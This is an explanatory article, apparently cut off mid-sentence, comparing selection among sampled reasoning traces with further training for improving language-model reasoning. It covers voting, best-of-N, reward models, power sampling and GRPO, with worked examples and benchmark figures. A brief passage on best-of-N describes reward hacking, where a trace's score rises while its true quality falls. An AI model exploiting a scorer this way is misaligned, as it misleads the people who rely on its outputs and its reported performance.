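# Selecting reasoning traces at inference time compared with training models to reason well

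## How selection and training act on a model's reasoning

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually picking each token at random from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. Models do better on questions that take several steps when they write out the steps before answering. The written steps and the final answer together form a *reasoning trace*. Because the model picks tokens at random, it can write different traces and reach different answers when given the same question twice.

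A developer can improve a model's reasoning in two broad ways. The first is *selection*, or reranking, which means sampling several traces for the same question, called *candidates*, and keeping the best one without changing the model. The second is to train the model further, so that any single trace is more likely to be good. "Good" can mean that the trace ends in the right answer, or that every step in it is correct. Traces meet one of these standards but not the other more often than one might expect.

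### One problem, several traces

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) includes an example from PaLM-540B, a Google model. Henry takes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. How far does he ride between the stops? The second stop is at mile 45, so the answer is 45 − 20 = 25 miles.

With greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every position, PaLM subtracts 20 from 60 and answers 40, without subtracting the last 15 miles. Two randomly sampled traces both reach 25. One computes 60 − 20 − 15, and the other first finds mile 45 and then subtracts 20.

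So the model could already write a correct solution but did not write one by default. Suppose the probability p that a freshly sampled trace ends in the right answer is 0.4 for this question. Selection draws several traces from the unchanged model and applies some rule to the finished traces, so p stays at 0.4. Training changes the model's weights, and with them the probability of every trace the model might write. If training goes well, p might rise to 0.7, and a single draw would be right more often than not.

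Whatever the rule, selection can only return a trace that the *base model* (the model before the training under discussion) produced, so it cannot help if p is zero.

### Rules for choosing among candidates

*Majority voting* samples N traces and returns the most common final answer, regardless of the steps that led to it. Wang and colleagues, who named the method self-consistency, reasoned that correct solutions reach the same answer even when their steps differ, while mistakes tend to lead to different answers. The method needs no additional model, but it requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. It doesn't work for essays, because no two match exactly.

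*Best-of-N* samples N traces and returns the one rated highest by a *scorer*, meaning any model or rule that rates a trace. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions to each test problem and returned the one a trained scorer rated highest. (The "best-of-k" of *V-STaR* (2024) is the same procedure.) Best-of-N doesn't need answers to match, so it extends to anything the scorer can rate. Its weakness is that choosing the highest-rated of many candidates also favours traces that the scorer overrates. This is one route to *reward hacking*, where the score rises while true quality falls.

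*Score-weighted voting* combines the two. It adds up the scores of the candidates that gave each final answer and picks the answer with the largest total. It then returns the highest-scoring trace with that answer.

An invented pool of six candidate traces for Henry's trip shows how the rules can lead to different answers. Three traces answer 40, with scores of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. Two answer 25, with scores of 0.6 and 0.5. One ends too early, after finding the position of the second stop, and answers 45 with the highest score, 0.7.

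| Final answer | Votes | Highest score | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 25 (correct) | 2 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 45 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Majority voting returns 40, best-of-N returns 45, and score-weighted voting returns 25. Other numbers would make a different rule win. In practice, the two scorer-based rules can perform similarly. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) found in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* that weighted voting lowered the error rate by about one percentage point compared with taking the top-scored trace.

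Wang and colleagues tested whether a model's own probabilities could be used to score its reasoning traces on GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues' set of grade-school maths word problems. Weighting each vote by the trace's length-adjusted probability gave 74.1% accuracy, compared with 74.4% for plain counting. The model assigned similar probabilities to its right and wrong traces, which is the usual reason for training a separate scorer.

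### What a scorer learns from

The two main kinds of trained scorer differ in their labels. An *outcome reward model* (ORM) learns from whether the final answer was right, while a *process reward model* (PRM) learns from whether each step so far is right. In the notation of *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), an ORM takes a question q and a whole response x and outputs the probability, ORM(q, x), that the final answer is correct. A PRM takes the question, the earlier steps and the current step x_t, and outputs a probability for that step alone.

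Another trace for Henry's trip reads, "He rode 20 miles to the first stop. He rode 15 more miles to the second stop, which makes 35. 60 − 35 = 25. The answer is 25." The second step misreads the question, since the second stop is at mile 45. The last step computes how much of the trip is left, which is not the distance required. The final answer of 25 is correct only by luck. The ORM's training label for this trace is "correct", while the PRM's labels are "correct" for the first step and "incorrect" from the second step on. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged that their scorer's training data contained such false positives, because they labelled solutions by the final answer alone.

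Outcome labels are attractive because they take little work to produce. A program compares each answer with the answer key, so a developer can label as many traces as the model generates. Step labels have traditionally needed people. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first major mistake in each solution, then labelled every step before it correct and that step and all later ones incorrect. This yielded 9,856 step labels over 1,560 solutions. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a harder mathematics dataset.

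Steps can be labeled more cheaply without human readers. In one baseline in *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026), a model writes eight continuations from each point in a trace, and the label for that point is based on how they turn out. The label then measures how often a model can still reach the right answer from that point, which is slightly different from what a human reader judges. Henry's bad second step would probably score rather well, because subtracting 35 from 60 is an obvious next step.

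A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a trace, and comparing traces requires combining those scores into one number per trace. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step probabilities, which gives the probability that every step is correct if the steps are treated as independent. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) uses the lowest step score instead. The choice matters for long traces. When the scores are multiplied, a trace with ten steps at 0.95 gets about 0.60, the same as a trace with one step at 0.60 and the rest at 1. Under the lowest-score rule, the first trace gets 0.95 and the second gets 0.60.

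### What each kind of training rewards

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model to imitate finished traces. Each question in the training set has a target trace, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of each token in it. Uesato and colleagues used the human-written solutions that come with GSM8K. SFT rewards resemblance to the target, so a different but equally valid solution earns no extra credit, and the model learns any mistakes the target contains.

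*Expert iteration* trains a model on its own filtered traces. The model writes many traces for each training question, a filter keeps the good ones, and SFT on those produces a slightly better model, which writes the next batch. Uesato and colleagues sampled 96 traces per problem and tried several filters. The simplest kept traces whose final answer was right, a method also known as the Self-Taught Reasoner, or STaR. Another kept the trace that an ORM scored highest. A third used a PRM on unfinished traces, sampling 96 possible next steps, keeping the best, and continuing from there. Expert iteration therefore reinforces whatever kind of trace its filter keeps. Because this training method includes selection, a sharp contrast between selecting and training is a little artificial.

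*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) is the method behind the reasoning models that appeared from late 2024, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the reward as positive (typically 1) if an automatic check passes and 0 otherwise. His example asks for the sum of the primes below 20. The model writes out its addition and puts 77 in a box, a short program checks that the boxed answer is 77, and the reward is 1. For code, the check is usually a set of unit tests, which run the program on known inputs. Training samples several answers to each of many questions, adjusts the weights to make the answers that passed more likely, and repeats. RLVR can revisit the same questions hundreds or thousands of times, whereas instruction-style SFT usually passes over its data once or twice.

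When a trace gets a reward of 1 for passing the check and 0 for failing, the average reward on a question is p, the chance that a sampled trace passes. RLVR directly optimizes p. The reward doesn't depend on how the trace reached its answer, so the lucky Henry trace gets the full reward, just as it passes a final-answer filter in expert iteration.

### How to measure the result

*Final-answer error* is the share of questions answered wrongly. *Trace error*, as Uesato and colleagues define it, is the share of correctly answered questions whose trace contains at least one wrong step. They restricted it to correct answers because an answer key is enough to filter out traces with wrong answers, but not traces that reach the right answer through a wrong step. Human readers measured it by checking 200 correctly answered problems for each model.

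Final-answer error is a share of all questions and trace error is a share of correct answers, so the two rates cannot be added together. A system with 15% final-answer error and 4% trace error gets 85% of answers right, and 96% of those have sound steps, so it answers 81.6% of all questions correctly and with sound steps.

For repeated sampling the usual measure is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k candidates is correct. Each independent sample fails with probability 1 − p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so for a single question

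pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.1, a single sample is correct 10% of the time, at least one of ten is correct 65% of the time, and at least one of fifty is correct 99.5% of the time. The average of pass@k over a benchmark's questions is called *coverage*, the share of questions with at least one correct candidate.

The formula applies to each question separately, and putting a benchmark's average p into it overestimates coverage. If one question has p = 0 and another has p = 0.2, the average is 0.1, for which the formula gives 65% coverage at ten samples. But the first question stays at 0% no matter how many samples the model draws, and the second reaches 89%, so the actual coverage is about 45%.

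Researchers don't know p exactly, so they estimate pass@k from samples. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) generated N samples for each question, counted the C correct ones, and used a standard formula to compute the chance that k samples picked from the N without replacement would include a correct one. If two of ten samples are correct and k = 5, the chance that all five picked are wrong is 56/252, so the estimate of pass@5 is 78%.

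### Why final accuracy is coverage times conversion

Coverage says nothing about whether the system returns the correct candidate once it has one. *Conversion* is the share of covered questions on which the selector does so. A selector that returns one of its candidates can be right only if a right candidate is there, which gives an exact identity:

final accuracy = coverage × conversion.

If coverage is 80% and conversion is 75%, then 80 out of 100 questions have at least one correct candidate. The selector returns a correct candidate on 75% of those 80, so final accuracy is 60%. In 20 of the 40 failures, no candidate was correct, so a better selector would not help. In the other 20, the selector returned a wrong candidate even though a correct one was available.

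Coverage and conversion can also move in opposite directions. Brown and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small 2024 model, solve MATH problems with up to 10,000 samples each. Coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. They tested majority voting and scorer-based selection rules, and the method that gained most over that range raised accuracy from 40.50% to 41.41%. Conversion, which is accuracy divided by coverage, fell from about 49% to 42%, offsetting nearly all of the gain in coverage.

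Ma, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct but Unselectable*, make this decomposition their subject, and they record a case simple enough to check by eye. The question comes from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam benchmark with up to ten options per question, and the right answer is J. The eight candidates, read by the program that extracts the chosen letter, came out as

–, A, –, A, –, A, J, F

where a dash marks a trace from which the program could extract no letter. J is there, so the question counts as covered. The vote returns A, three to one. Score-weighted voting would have rescued J only if that one trace had outscored the three A traces combined.

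The dashes also matter, because the selector can't use a trace if the program can't read its answer. A trace may reach the right option and then break off, or give the option's text where the program expects a letter. Ma and colleagues scored the same set of candidates for the 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions in two ways. Coverage was 3.7% and final accuracy about 1% when the program looked for numbers, compared with 40.7% and 23.6% when it looked for letters. This mismatch is extreme, but it shows that reported coverage depends on how answers are read as well as on the model.

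Their remedy is a processing stage that completes broken-off traces, puts answers into the expected form and removes duplicates before the traces reach the selector. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, final accuracy rose from 5.6% to 19.2%. On MMLU-Pro, coverage rose by seven points but final accuracy fell by almost one. The MMLU-Pro loss was larger with majority voting as the selector, because the vote converted only 261 of the 1,620 newly covered questions, and conversion dropped from 57% to 48% on questions covered both before and after processing. The extra candidates included some right answers but also many wrong ones that competed with them. Something similar happened on GSM8K when the researchers gave the selector sixteen processed candidates per question instead of eight. Coverage rose from 64% to 82%, but conversion fell from 57% to 40% and final accuracy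 from 36.3% to 33.0%.

Changing only the selector has effects of the same size. With coverage fixed at 45% on the processed GPQA candidates, final accuracy ranged from 18.7% to 28.3% across four selectors. The main generator in these experiments was Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and the processing used extra computation to complete traces. These accuracy levels are therefore weak evidence of how stronger systems would perform, although the same arithmetic applies to them.

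Coverage can be misleading, particularly on multiple-choice questions, because a model can guess the right option. Eight random guesses among ten options include the right one 57% of the time, which is higher than the coverage Ma and colleagues measured on MMLU-Pro. The lone J may have been derived or guessed, and we can't tell which from the tally.

The argument for selection is that models already write some correct traces for many questions they get wrong, so the effort should go into finding those traces. The argument for training is that a model should write a correct trace the first time, since selection requires generating N traces for every question and can return only what the model already produces. The argument for doing both is that a scorer that can pick good traces can also provide the training signal, and a better-trained model then produces better traces to select from.

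## The case for selecting from what the model already produces

People who favour selection usually argue that reinforcement learning mostly raises the probability of traces the base model could already write, and adds few new ones. If so, a better way of sampling from the base model should give the same gains without training. Karan and Du (2025) argue for this view, known as *distribution sharpening*, in *Reasoning with Sampling*. They observe that a trained model's traces cluster where the base model's probabilities were highest, and cite findings that base models catch up with trained ones when both get many attempts at each question.

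### Training as reweighting

Reinforcement learning often maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, write the objective as

average of r(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_base),

where r(x) is the reward for trace x, π is the model in training, and β sets the size of the penalty. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

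KL(π ‖ π_base) = Σ π(x) · log(π(x) / π_base(x)).

This measure is the average, over the traces that the new model writes, of the logarithm of the factor by which each trace's probability has changed. It is zero if the probabilities have not changed. With natural logarithms, its unit is the *nat*.

This objective has an exact optimum:

π(x) ∝ π_base(x) · exp(r(x)/β).

The ideal trained model multiplies each of the base model's probabilities by a factor that depends only on the reward, then rescales them to sum to one. Suppose the base model answers the problem about Henry's bike trip correctly with probability 0.4, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With β = 0.8, the probability of each correct trace relative to each incorrect one rises by a factor of about 3.5. The chance of a right answer rises to 0.70, at a divergence of 0.18 nats from the base model. With β =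 0.2, it rises to 0.99. In both cases, the correct traces keep the same probabilities relative to one another, and a trace with probability zero stays at zero.

Best-of-N is a reweighting too. Rank every trace the base model can write by its score, and let u be the share of the model's probability that lies at or below a given trace. Best-of-N returns that trace if it turns up and the other N − 1 candidates all score lower, so its probability changes by a factor of N·u^(N−1), assuming no ties. With N = 16, the factor is close to 16 for the top-scoring traces and about 0.0005 for one in the middle of the ranking. Averaging the logarithm of the factor gives a divergence of

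log N − (N − 1)/N,

which is about 1.8 nats for N = 16 and 3.6 for N = 100. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives this figure as an upper bound, because the true divergence is smaller when the model has few distinct traces to offer. If it can write only two, equally likely, then best-of-16 nearly always returns the better one, but that only doubles its probability and the divergence is 0.69 nats. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) develops estimators for the actual value.

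So training and selection are the same kind of operation, but their compute requirements are very different. Best-of-N can't multiply the probability of any trace by more than N. If a correct trace turns up once in a thousand samples, even a perfect scorer choosing among 16 candidates returns one at most 1.6% of the time. Training has no such ceiling. With β = 0.1, the formula raises the probability of a correct trace on the same question from 0.001 to 0.96. To move Δ nats from the base model, best-of-N needs at least e^Δ candidates for every question, which is 8 for two nats and about 22,000 for ten.

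### What the formula leaves out

A language model gives every token some probability, however small, so every possible trace has a probability above zero, even one containing a proof that no mathematician has found yet. The claim that training only reweights the base model is therefore true of nearly any training. It becomes interesting only when it is quantitative, meaning that good traces are already likely enough to turn up in a practical number of samples.

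Training also has to find them in a finite number of samples. The usual RLVR algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of answers to each question and compares their rewards. If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, their rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from that question. This happened in 234 of 600 groups in a small GRPO run reported in *Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026).

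The formula also treats each question separately, using the rewards for that question. In practice, developers train a single set of weights on some questions and then use the model on others, and the formula doesn't determine how training affects those other questions. Karan and Du trained models with GRPO on MATH problems, then tested them on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks graded by unit tests. GRPO raised accuracy from 32.9% to 53.7% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, but lowered it from 21.3% to 13.4% for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini-instruct.

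Selecting a reasoning trace is hard on new questions because there is no answer key and a trained scorer may be wrong. Karan and Du score traces with the base model's own probabilities, so they need neither an answer key nor a trained scorer.

### How power sampling works

Their method, *power sampling*, aims to draw traces from the distribution

π_α(x) ∝ π_base(x)^α,

with α = 4 in most of their experiments. A trace that was twice as likely as another becomes sixteen times as likely. As Talwar and colleagues show, this is also the optimum of the training objective above if the reward is the base model's own log-probability for the trace, times β(α − 1). Power sampling thus aims at the result of a reinforcement learning run that rewards confidence and never checks an answer.

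Lowering the temperature to 1/α also raises probabilities to the power α, but one token at a time, without regard to what each token leads to. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a toy model that has to add 2 and 2. The model starts by planning with probability 0.4 or by guessing with probability 0.6. Planning leads to the right answer 95% of the time, and guessing 55%. With α = 4, the four possible traces have these probabilities:

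| Trace | Base model | Low temperature | Power distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, answer 4 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Plan, answer 5 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Guess, answer 4 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Guess, answer 5 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Right answer in total | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.86 |

The power distribution favours planning because the most probable complete trace starts with it. Low-temperature sampling selects guessing instead, since that is the more likely first word.

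The example works because the likeliest trace is also a correct one. If guessing always gave 5, that wrong trace would have probability 0.6, and the power distribution would cut the chance of a right answer from 38% to 14%. The benefit depends on the base model assigning higher probability to its correct traces than to its wrong ones.

Nobody can sample from the power distribution directly, because rescaling the probabilities would mean adding them up over every possible trace. Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method from statistics that needs only ratios of probabilities. It builds up a trace in blocks:

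1. Write the next 192 tokens at temperature 0.25.
2. Pick a random position anywhere in the text so far, and rewrite everything from there to the end of the block.
3. Accept the new version with probability min(1, A), where A = (π_base(new) / π_base(old))^α · q(old | new) / q(new | old). Otherwise keep the old one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then start the next block.

Here q(new | old) is the chance that the rewriting step produces the new version from the old one. The second ratio in A corrects for versions that come up often only because the rewriting step tends to produce them. If that ratio is 1, the sampler always accepts a more probable version and has a 1 in 16 chance of accepting one that is half as probable. With enough repetitions, this procedure provably converges to the power distribution, but ten may not be enough.

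### Results against a trained model

Karan and Du compared power sampling with GRPO models trained on MATH. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, when each method returns one answer per question. MATH500 is a 500-problem subset of the MATH test set.

| Benchmark and model | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
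| MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| MATH500, Phi-3.5-mini | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-7B | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| HumanEval, Phi-3.5-mini | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| GPQA Diamond, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| GPQA Diamond, Qwen2.5-7B | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| GPQA Diamond, Phi-3.5-mini | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

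On MATH500, where the questions resemble GRPO's training data, power sampling uses no reward yet comes within four points of GRPO on both Qwen models. It adds 25 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but lowering the temperature alone adds 19.

Power sampling beats GRPO on HumanEval with all three models, though on Qwen2.5-Math-7B it solves only six more problems, 94 against 88. The huge gap on Phi-3.5-mini is probably due mostly to a poor training run, since GRPO raised that model's score by less than a point even on mathematics. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to keep only the strings that start with a given prefix, and the GRPO model's code looks for the prefix twice in a row. On GPQA Diamond, GRPO is ahead on both Qwen models, and the two methods differ by one question on Phi-3.5-mini.

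Power sampling also works where no program can check the answer. On AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4-turbo judges responses to 805 general requests, it scored higher than GRPO with all three models, although ordinary low-temperature sampling scored higher still on Phi-3.5-mini.

This rewriting multiplies the number of tokens generated, relative to ordinary sampling, by about N_MCMC · T / (4B), where N_MCMC is the number of rewriting steps per block, T is the length of the trace and B is the block size. With ten steps, 679 tokens and blocks of 192, the sampler generates 8.84 times as many tokens. The multiplier grows with the length of the trace, so a trace ten times as long would take about 88 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling of the same length. Karan and Du point out that running their sampler on a set of questions takes about as much generation as one pass of GRPO over the same number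 of questions. But the sampler repeats this extra generation for every new question, whereas training is done once.

### Cheaper samplers

Several groups have since made sampling from the power distribution faster. Ji and colleagues proved that this distribution equals the low-temperature distribution times a correction for each possible next token, which depends on how probable the continuations after that token are. They estimate the correction by generating eight short continuations for each of the eight most likely tokens. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this took 0.22 minutes per problem instead of 2.5, and accuracy was slightly higher, at 75.8%.

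Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, keep the Metropolis–Hastings steps but apply them only where the model's next-token prediction is uncertain. They found that more than half of the blocks in HumanEval solutions contain no such point, and their sampler skips these. The fastest version ran up to 12.6 times faster than the original sampler. The version that reached 75.8% on MATH500 was between 1.1 and 4.5 times faster on that benchmark. The accuracies in their main table are the best over four settings of the skipping threshold, so they slightly overstate the method's performance. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) also builds on the original rewriting step.

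Power-SMC, by Azizi and colleagues, extends many partial traces in parallel instead of rewriting one at a time. It weights each trace based on the power distribution, and occasionally discards traces with low weights and copies those with high ones. "SMC" stands for sequential Monte Carlo, the general name for this technique.

Ji and colleagues also tested ordinary majority voting over 16 traces. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it scored 78.9%, above every power sampler and about level with GRPO's 78.5%. With the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 67.0%, below their sampler's 70.8%. These results support selection in general more than power sampling in particular, at least on questions whose answers a program can compare.

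Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) found in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* that combining the two methods, by voting among sharpened traces, often lowers accuracy. Suppose three different traces lead to the right answer, each with probability 0.15, and one wrong trace has probability 0.30. The right answer wins a vote, 0.45 to 0.30. But if each trace's probability is first raised to the fourth power, the wrong answer wins by more than five to one. Yang and colleagues sampled eight traces per question from the base model and weighted them according to the power distribution. Scores fell in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark. The worst drop was from 34.1% to 15.7%, for a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model on olympiad mathematics.

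In a typical setting, the average probability of a correct trace rose from 43.3% to 46.4%, but the right answer went from 13 points ahead of the strongest wrong answer to 7 points behind it. To address this, Yang and colleagues weight traces by their rank within the question and cap the bonus for the top ones. This removed nearly all of the losses, but its largest gain over plain voting was only 1.5 points.

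### Whether the power distribution explains the gains

Talwar and colleagues accept that power samplers improve accuracy but dispute the reason. They argue that the samplers never get near the power distribution at realistic budgets and are just searching for probable traces.

Their diagnostics support the first part. At α = 4, the Metropolis–Hastings sampler behaves almost like a hill climber, accepting a new version of a trace when the base model assigns it a higher probability and otherwise keeping the current one. In Power-SMC, a population of 64 partial traces shrank to an effective size of about 8 within 64 tokens, and by the end all the traces descended from only six distinct beginnings. Raising α from 1.5 to 4 barely changed the probability of the resulting traces, though it should have had a large effect.

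If search explains the gains, simpler searches should do about as well. Talwar and colleagues tried best-of-N, scoring each trace by the base model's log-probability, either summed over the trace or averaged per token. They also tried a cruder version of Power-SMC that keeps the 4 most probable of 16 partial traces every 64 tokens and copies them. In a third method, which they call Power-RLOO, they used reinforcement learning to train models directly toward the power distribution, with the base model's log-probability as the reward. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

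| Method | MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B-Base | MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GPQA Diamond, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain decoding | 39.0 | 73.1 | 35.9 |
| Low temperature | 63.1 | 75.4 | 35.1 |
| Best-of-N, summed | 62.6 | 75.9 | 36.5 |
| Best-of-N, averaged | 67.2 | 77.0 | 36.5 |
| Best-of-N with copying | 70.0 | 76.9 | 32.6 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 76.9 | 35.8 |
| Power-RLOO | collapsed | 78.4 | 41.0 |

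On the base model, low temperature accounts for 24 of the 32 points that Power-SMC gains on MATH500, and the crude copying rule recovers nearly all the rest. This is good evidence that the gains don't come from closely approximating the power distribution.

The base model, trained toward this target, collapsed into writing answers too short to be useful. Short traces have an advantage because every extra token multiplies a trace's probability by a number below one. At 0.95 per token, a 20-token trace is about 60 times as probable as a 100-token one, and raising both probabilities to the fourth power increases that ratio to about 13 million. The samplers avoided this collapse only because they fell so far short of their target. The Instruct model, whose earlier training had made its answer lengths more stable, got the best scores in the table. On Phi-3.5-mini, the trained version scored 43.6%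 on MATH500, below Power-SMC's 46.6%.

The table includes no model trained with RLVR, so it can't show whether sampling matches that kind of training. Talwar and colleagues also write that best-of-N with averaged log-probability beats even their trained model on GPQA, but in their own figures it scored lower, with 36.5% against 41.0% on the Instruct model and 28.7% against 29.2% on Phi-3.5-mini. Their plain-decoding score for the base model is 39.0%, while Karan and Du report 49.8%. Talwar and colleagues cut traces off at 1,564 tokens and Karan and Du at 3,072, which may explain part of the gap. The two papers' gains over plain decoding are therefore not comparable, although their low-temperature scores agree closely.

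### Training a model to imitate the sampler

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also trained models toward the power distribution, and theirs didn't collapse, even on base models. Their method uses no reference answers. The model generates 16 candidates, a frozen copy of the original model weights them as Power-SMC would, and the model is trained on the candidates in proportion to their weights.

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 250 MATH500 problems, one low-temperature trace from the original model was right 66.8% of the time, and running the sampler with 16 candidates raised this to 79.2%. A single trace from the trained model reached 78.4%, a gain 94% as large as the sampler's. Running the sampler on the trained model added only 1.6 points.

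Two details may explain why this worked where Power-RLOO failed. First, the weighting removes the reward for brevity, because a finished candidate keeps losing weight at the average rate of the unfinished ones. Second, the models stopped well short of the target sharpening. In an experiment with a smaller model, the sharpening it learned corresponded to an exponent of at most about 2, while the target was 4.

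The model improved by 12 points on MATH500 without anyone telling it which answers were right, so it must already have been able to produce the better traces often enough for a sampler to find them. This supports the case for selection, but it weakens the case for selecting at inference time. Once a sampler has found the better traces, a developer can train the model to write them directly and stop generating 16 candidates for every question.

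The comparison with RLVR is less clear. When both methods started from Qwen3-8B-Base and generated 9,600 answers each, the new method beat GRPO by 3.75 points on MATH500 and 4.00 on GSM8K. Each difference is between one and two standard errors, and both runs were much smaller than published GRPO runs. If GRPO is mostly sharpening, further sharpening should do little for a model that has already had extensive GRPO training. This can be tested on DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, a released model trained with GRPO. Ji and colleagues' sampler raised its MATH500 score by one point, from 49.2% to 50.2%, compared with ten points for the version without GRPO. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues gained 4.4 points by training the same model, so GRPO had left some room for improvement through sharpening.

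## The case for training the reasoning itself

Selection leaves a model's weaknesses in place. If a model tends to overlook the last 15 miles of Henry's trip, it will make similar mistakes on similar problems, and best-of-N has to generate extra candidates each time to get around them. Training can make the mistake itself rarer, so that every later trace is more likely to be right. The case for training gets stronger as traces get longer, because one wrong step can make a long solution wrong.

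### How small errors compound

Suppose a problem takes T steps, the model gets each step right with probability s, and one wrong step ruins the trace. A trace is then sound with probability s^T, so getting a sound one takes 1/s^T samples on average.

| Steps | Sound traces, s = 0.95 | Samples per sound trace | Sound traces, s = 0.99 | Samples per sound trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 1.7 | 90% | 1.1 |
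| 100 | 0.6% | 169 | 37% | 2.7 |
| 200 | 0.004% | 28,500 | 13% | 7.5 |

For a trace of 100 steps, raising s, the probability that each step is correct, from 0.95 to 0.99 cuts the average number of samples needed to get a correct trace from 169 to about 3. Training that reduces each step's error rate by four-fifths therefore reduces sampling by 98%. At a given s, doubling the number of steps squares the number of samples needed.

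A developer who wants a 95% chance that at least one 100-step candidate is sound needs 505 samples at s = 0.95 and 7 at s = 0.99, which is more than the average in both cases. The scorer also has to distinguish the sound trace from the others, and more than fifty of those 505 candidates would contain only one or two mistakes.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the formula to find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to one half. This length is about ln 0.5 / ln s, where s is the step accuracy, which gives 14 steps at 0.95, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. A model may therefore still be getting much better at long problems late in training, when its step accuracy seems to be barely improving.

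### What the calculation assumes

The formula assumes that step accuracy is constant, that errors are independent, and that the model never repairs a mistake. None of these assumptions is quite true, and relaxing them sometimes strengthens the case for selection.

Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time.

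Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at that point when the history had no errors, but they too were less accurate when it did.

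This effect matters less for the formula than one might expect, because a single error already makes a trace unsound. The relevant accuracy is therefore the accuracy of steps with no earlier error. An average over all steps includes the less accurate steps after a first mistake, so it underestimates how many traces are sound. The effect does, however, make recovery harder.

Qwen3 models with thinking enabled, which Alibaba had trained with reinforcement learning, were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the training may have made the models less inclined to continue whatever pattern they see. But these models also don't see their reasoning from earlier turns, which may explain the result instead. Removing old turns from the context also helped models without such training.

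The same researchers tried a form of selection. At each turn they sampled many direct answers from Google's Gemma3-12B, using as many tokens in total as one written-out chain of reasoning, and returned the most common answer. This helped only a little, much less than having the model write out its steps. The result favours longer reasoning over more samples. It is weaker evidence for training, since prompting alone got Gemma to write out its steps.

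Newer models still lose accuracy over long sequences. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark of 3D worlds built in code, GPT-6 Astra's score on 13-step tasks was roughly a fifth of its score on short ones. The same model's performance declined much less when it ran inside OpenAI's Codex CLI, a coding tool, so the rate of decline depends on more than the model's weights.

Errors also cluster by question. Suppose step accuracy is 0.99 on half of the questions and 0.91 on the other half. The average is still 0.95, but 18% of 100-step traces are sound instead of 0.6%. Nearly all of these are on the easier half, where selection needs about three samples per sound trace, compared with about 12,500 on the harder half. Selection therefore does better overall than the simple formula predicts, but far worse on the questions where the model is least accurate.

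Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object to a version of the argument that counts tokens instead of steps. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used that version in 2023 to argue that models which write one token at a time are doomed on long outputs. Arbuzov and colleagues reply that only some tokens carry much risk. They propose

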